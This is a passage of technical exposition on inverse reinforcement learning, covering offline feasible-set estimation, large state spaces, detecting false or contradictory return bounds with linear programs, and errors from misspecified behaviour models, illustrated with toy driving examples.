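Most observers have a fixed set of recordings and can't request samples of any actions it leaves out. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this case for an optimal expert. To decide whether a reward is feasible, the observer must compare the expert with every alternative, including those whose consequences nobody has recorded. Even infinitely many recordings of the same kind would not reveal those consequences, so the observer can't learn the exact feasible set.

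The observer can instead estimate two sets, one inside the set of rewards that make the expert optimal and one containing it. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the unrecorded actions lead to. The outer set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal for at least one possibility consistent with the recordings. In the toy car example, suppose the expert always brakes early and no one was recorded braking late.

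| Reward for early, late, gravel | Is the expert optimal? | Inner set | Outer set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | Yes, wherever braking late leads | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | Only if braking late keeps the car out of the gravel | No | Yes |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | No, wherever braking late leads | No | No |

An observer who wants a worst-case guarantee should use the outer set, because it can't exclude the true reward if the expert is optimal. The inner set is useful for finding a reward that certainly makes the expert optimal. It is never empty if rewards can be negative, because it includes the reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others, though that reward reveals little about what the expert wants.

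Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating these sets. The simpler one, IRLO, may wrongly leave out some rewards and include others. PIRLO requires more data but adds a safety margin for sampling error, so that with high probability its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains every feasible reward.

Missing actions cause less trouble for return intervals and for gaps between recorded policies because, unlike regret bounds, these don't involve unrecorded rivals.

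### Large state spaces

The feasible set is hard to estimate when a problem has very many states, even if the observer can collect new data. Suppose there are a million equally likely starting states, with one choice between A and B in each. The observer has seen the expert pick A in all but one of them and guesses A for the last. If the expert picks B there, the estimated set contains a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B in that state. The nearest correct reward gives both actions 0.5, so the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets is at least 0.5. The observer therefore has to see the expert in every state, although each contributes only a millionth of the return.

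*Reward Compatibility* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can efficiently estimate the feasible set in large state spaces. This holds even for linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted combinations of known features.

The paper therefore proposes measuring a reward's compatibility with the expert by the expert's regret under that reward. In the example with a million states, a mistake about one state changes this regret by at most a millionth. The observer proposes a reward, and the CATY-IRL algorithm estimates the expert's regret and compares it with a threshold. It estimates the expert's return from demonstrations and the best achievable return by exploring the environment. In a linear problem with k features, the exploration needs on the order of H⁵k(k + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of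 the number of states. In small problems, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as Metelli and colleagues' figure for the whole feasible set, so the method's advantage is in large problems.

An observer with several demonstrators can check a proposed reward against each regret limit in this way. But the algorithm evaluates only the rewards it is given and doesn't search for the worst one, so it can't provide the diameter of the feasible set or the minimax error. A graded measure does tolerate slightly wrong limits better than a pass/fail test. If the limit is 0.10 and a reward gives the expert a regret of 0.11, the observer can see that the reward only just fails.

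### A false bound that fits the data

In the original three-option example, policy A's return is between 0.6 and 0.7, and policy B's is between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose somebody misread B's score, and the true reward is (0.5, 0.8, 0.1). A's return is then 0.65, within its bounds, but B's is 0.45, above its upper bound of 0.3. The feasible set is the same as before, and it excludes the true reward. Action 1 is optimal under every feasible reward, so the observer calculates a worst-case regret of zero and plays action 1. It earns 0.5, which is 0.3 less than action 2 would have earned.

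The observer couldn't have detected the mistake from the data, because both intervals would have been correct if the reward had been (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). Even testing policy C, which plays each action a third of the time, wouldn't reveal it, because the observer's best guess for C's return, 0.467, equals the true return. Testing action 2 by itself would reveal the mistake, because the bounds imply a return of at most 0.6 and the true return is 0.8.

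### Contradictory bounds

Suppose somebody does test action 2 and reports a return between 0.75 and 0.85. No reward now satisfies every bound, because B's upper limit keeps r₂ at or below 0.6. A linear program can detect this. The observer allows every performance bound to be off by the same amount t, while keeping each reward between 0 and 1, and asks the solver for the smallest possible t:

minimise t, subject to lₖ − t ≤ dₖ·r ≤ uₖ + t for every policy k, and t ≥ 0.

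If the smallest t is zero, the bounds are consistent. Here it is 0.05. Lowering the new lower limit by 0.05 allows r₂ to be 0.7, and raising B's upper limit by 0.05 allows r₂ + r₃ to be 0.7.

The solver also supplies weights on the bounds that prove the contradiction, much like the dual certificates for predictions. Here, the weights are positive only on B's upper limit, the new lower limit and r₃ ≥ 0. If the scale from 0 to 1 is correct, at least one of the two performance bounds is false, but the weights don't show which.

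The smallest relaxation makes the bounds consistent but not necessarily true. With t = 0.05, the remaining rewards run from (0.4, 0.7, 0) to (0.8, 0.7, 0) and still do not include the true reward. To include it, the observer would have to raise B's upper limit by 0.15.

The answer also depends on how the observer measures the relaxation. Minimising the sum of the corrections, instead of the largest one, raises B's upper limit by 0.075 and leaves the others unchanged. B's bound is indeed the wrong one, but this method picks it only because raising B's limit by 0.01 allows r₂ to rise by 0.02. The result isn't evidence that B's measurement was less reliable. An observer who has such evidence can give corrections to B a smaller weight in the linear program. Otherwise, it is safer to drop both conflicting bounds until somebody has checked them.

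This test cannot detect a false bound if all the bounds are upper limits on regret, because a constant reward always satisfies them. A contradiction is possible only if the observer also has some return intervals or positive performance gaps.

### Tighter bounds and the risk of excluding the truth

A tighter bound leaves a smaller feasible set but is more likely to be false. Suppose measurements in the three-option example give returns of 0.65 for A and 0.25 for B, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.025. The observer must choose the width of the intervals around these measurements. The diameter in the table is the largest difference in any component of the reward, and the last column gives the probability that intervals of the given width contain both true returns.

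| Interval around each measurement | Diameter of the feasible set | Chance that both intervals are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.025 | 0.3 | 47% |
| ±0.05 | 0.4 | 91% |
| ±0.075 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| ±0.1 | 0.6 | 99.99% |

The risk of excluding the true reward grows with the number of bounds, since a single false bound excludes it. With 20 policies and intervals of ±0.05, the chance that all the intervals are right is only about 39 per cent. Widening them to about ±0.076 raises it to 95 per cent, so a fairly small increase in width protects against random error, even with many policies. These probabilities don't cover a faulty timer or an overconfident judge, whose errors may be much larger than the scatter of the measurements suggests.

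Lazzati and Metelli describe the same trade-off for assumptions about behaviour. An observer with recordings of someone demonstrating safe driving can assume that the driver is optimal, makes random mistakes of a certain kind, or only has regret below some limit. A stricter assumption lowers the error the observer can calculate, but it may increase the error from a wrong assumption, which the observer can't calculate.

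In the two-action example, suppose an expert always picks A. If the observer assumes that the expert is optimal, playing A has a worst-case regret of zero. If the observer assumes only that the expert's regret is at most 0.1, the best policy has a worst-case regret of about 0.09. But if B is better by 0.1, an observer who assumes the expert is optimal and plays A loses 0.1 while believing that no loss is possible.

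Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback where possible and adopting a stricter assumption only if it seems realistic. They accept some misspecification if the final result is still good enough. If no realistic assumption makes the calculated error small enough, they conclude that the available data are insufficient for the application.

An observer can also check how much a decision depends on the bounds by loosening them and repeating the calculation. In the original three-option example, action 1 has a worst-case regret of zero. If A's lower limit and B's upper limit are both wrong by t, r₁ can be as low as 0.6 − 4t while r₂ is as high as 0.6 + 2t, so action 1's regret can reach 6t. An error of 0.01 in each limit can therefore lead to a regret of 0.06. This calculation shows which limits are worth checking, though not whether they are wrong.

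### Errors in the model of behaviour

Skalse and Abate study the effect of wrong assumptions about how a person's reward relates to their behaviour. They find that the three common expert models described in the section on size all tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can rule out the true reward. Suppose a driver can earn 0.5 now or 0.6 at the next step, and the observer knows only the first reward. The driver's discount factor is γ = 0.9, so the later reward is worth 0.54 now and the driver waits. An observer who assumes γ = 0.8 infers that the later reward must be at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which excludes the true value of 0.6.

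People's behaviour also differs from the standard models in more complicated ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people tend to discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially and are often sensitive to risk. They also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce those errors. But it is difficult to learn both the behavioural model and the reward from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations can always arrive at degenerate ones.

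Regret limits avoid part of this problem because they don't require a model of why people make mistakes. Whether a driver is impatient, cautious or careless, the true reward stays feasible as long as the driver's regret is within the limit. But the observer still needs the right transition probabilities and discount factor to calculate regret.

Return intervals are less sensitive to these errors if rewards are between 0 and 1. In the toy car example, a driver who always brakes late spends 90 per cent of the discounted time in the gravel when γ = 0.9 and 95 per cent when γ = 0.95. Using the wrong discount factor changes the calculated return by at most 0.05, so the observer can widen the interval to allow for the error.

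### Tuning unknown regret limits

Kim and colleagues assume in their recovery theorems that the stated regret limits don't exclude any of the rewards they want to recover. When the limits are unknown, they suggest tightening them while monitoring validation performance and the penalties for violating the constraints. They describe this as a heuristic and leave more principled methods to future work.

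This advice can fail because both signals can still look good after the true reward has become infeasible. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the true reward is (1, 0). One driver picks A 80 per cent of the time, for a regret of 0.2, and another picks A 60 per cent of the time, for a regret of 0.4. The observer gives both drivers the same regret limit and lowers it from 0.5. The true reward becomes infeasible once the limit falls below 0.4, but the feasible set keeps shrinking smoothly and never becomes empty. At a limit of 0.1, every feasible reward makes A better than B by at most 0.25.

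Suppose the observer validates the learned reward by checking whether it ranks the first driver above the second. Any reward that favours A passes this test, including many feasible ones. But if a rule change then lowers A's reward by 0.3, B is better under every feasible reward, so the observer switches to B, even though A is still worth 0.7 and B is worth 0 under the true reward.

A useful validation test must therefore measure how much better one policy is than another, not just which one is better. In this example, a measured gap of 0.2 between the two drivers' returns would show that A is better than B by 1, since the first driver picks A 20 percentage points more often. The observer could then add this gap to the bounds, and any limit below 0.4 would produce a contradiction that a linear program can detect.
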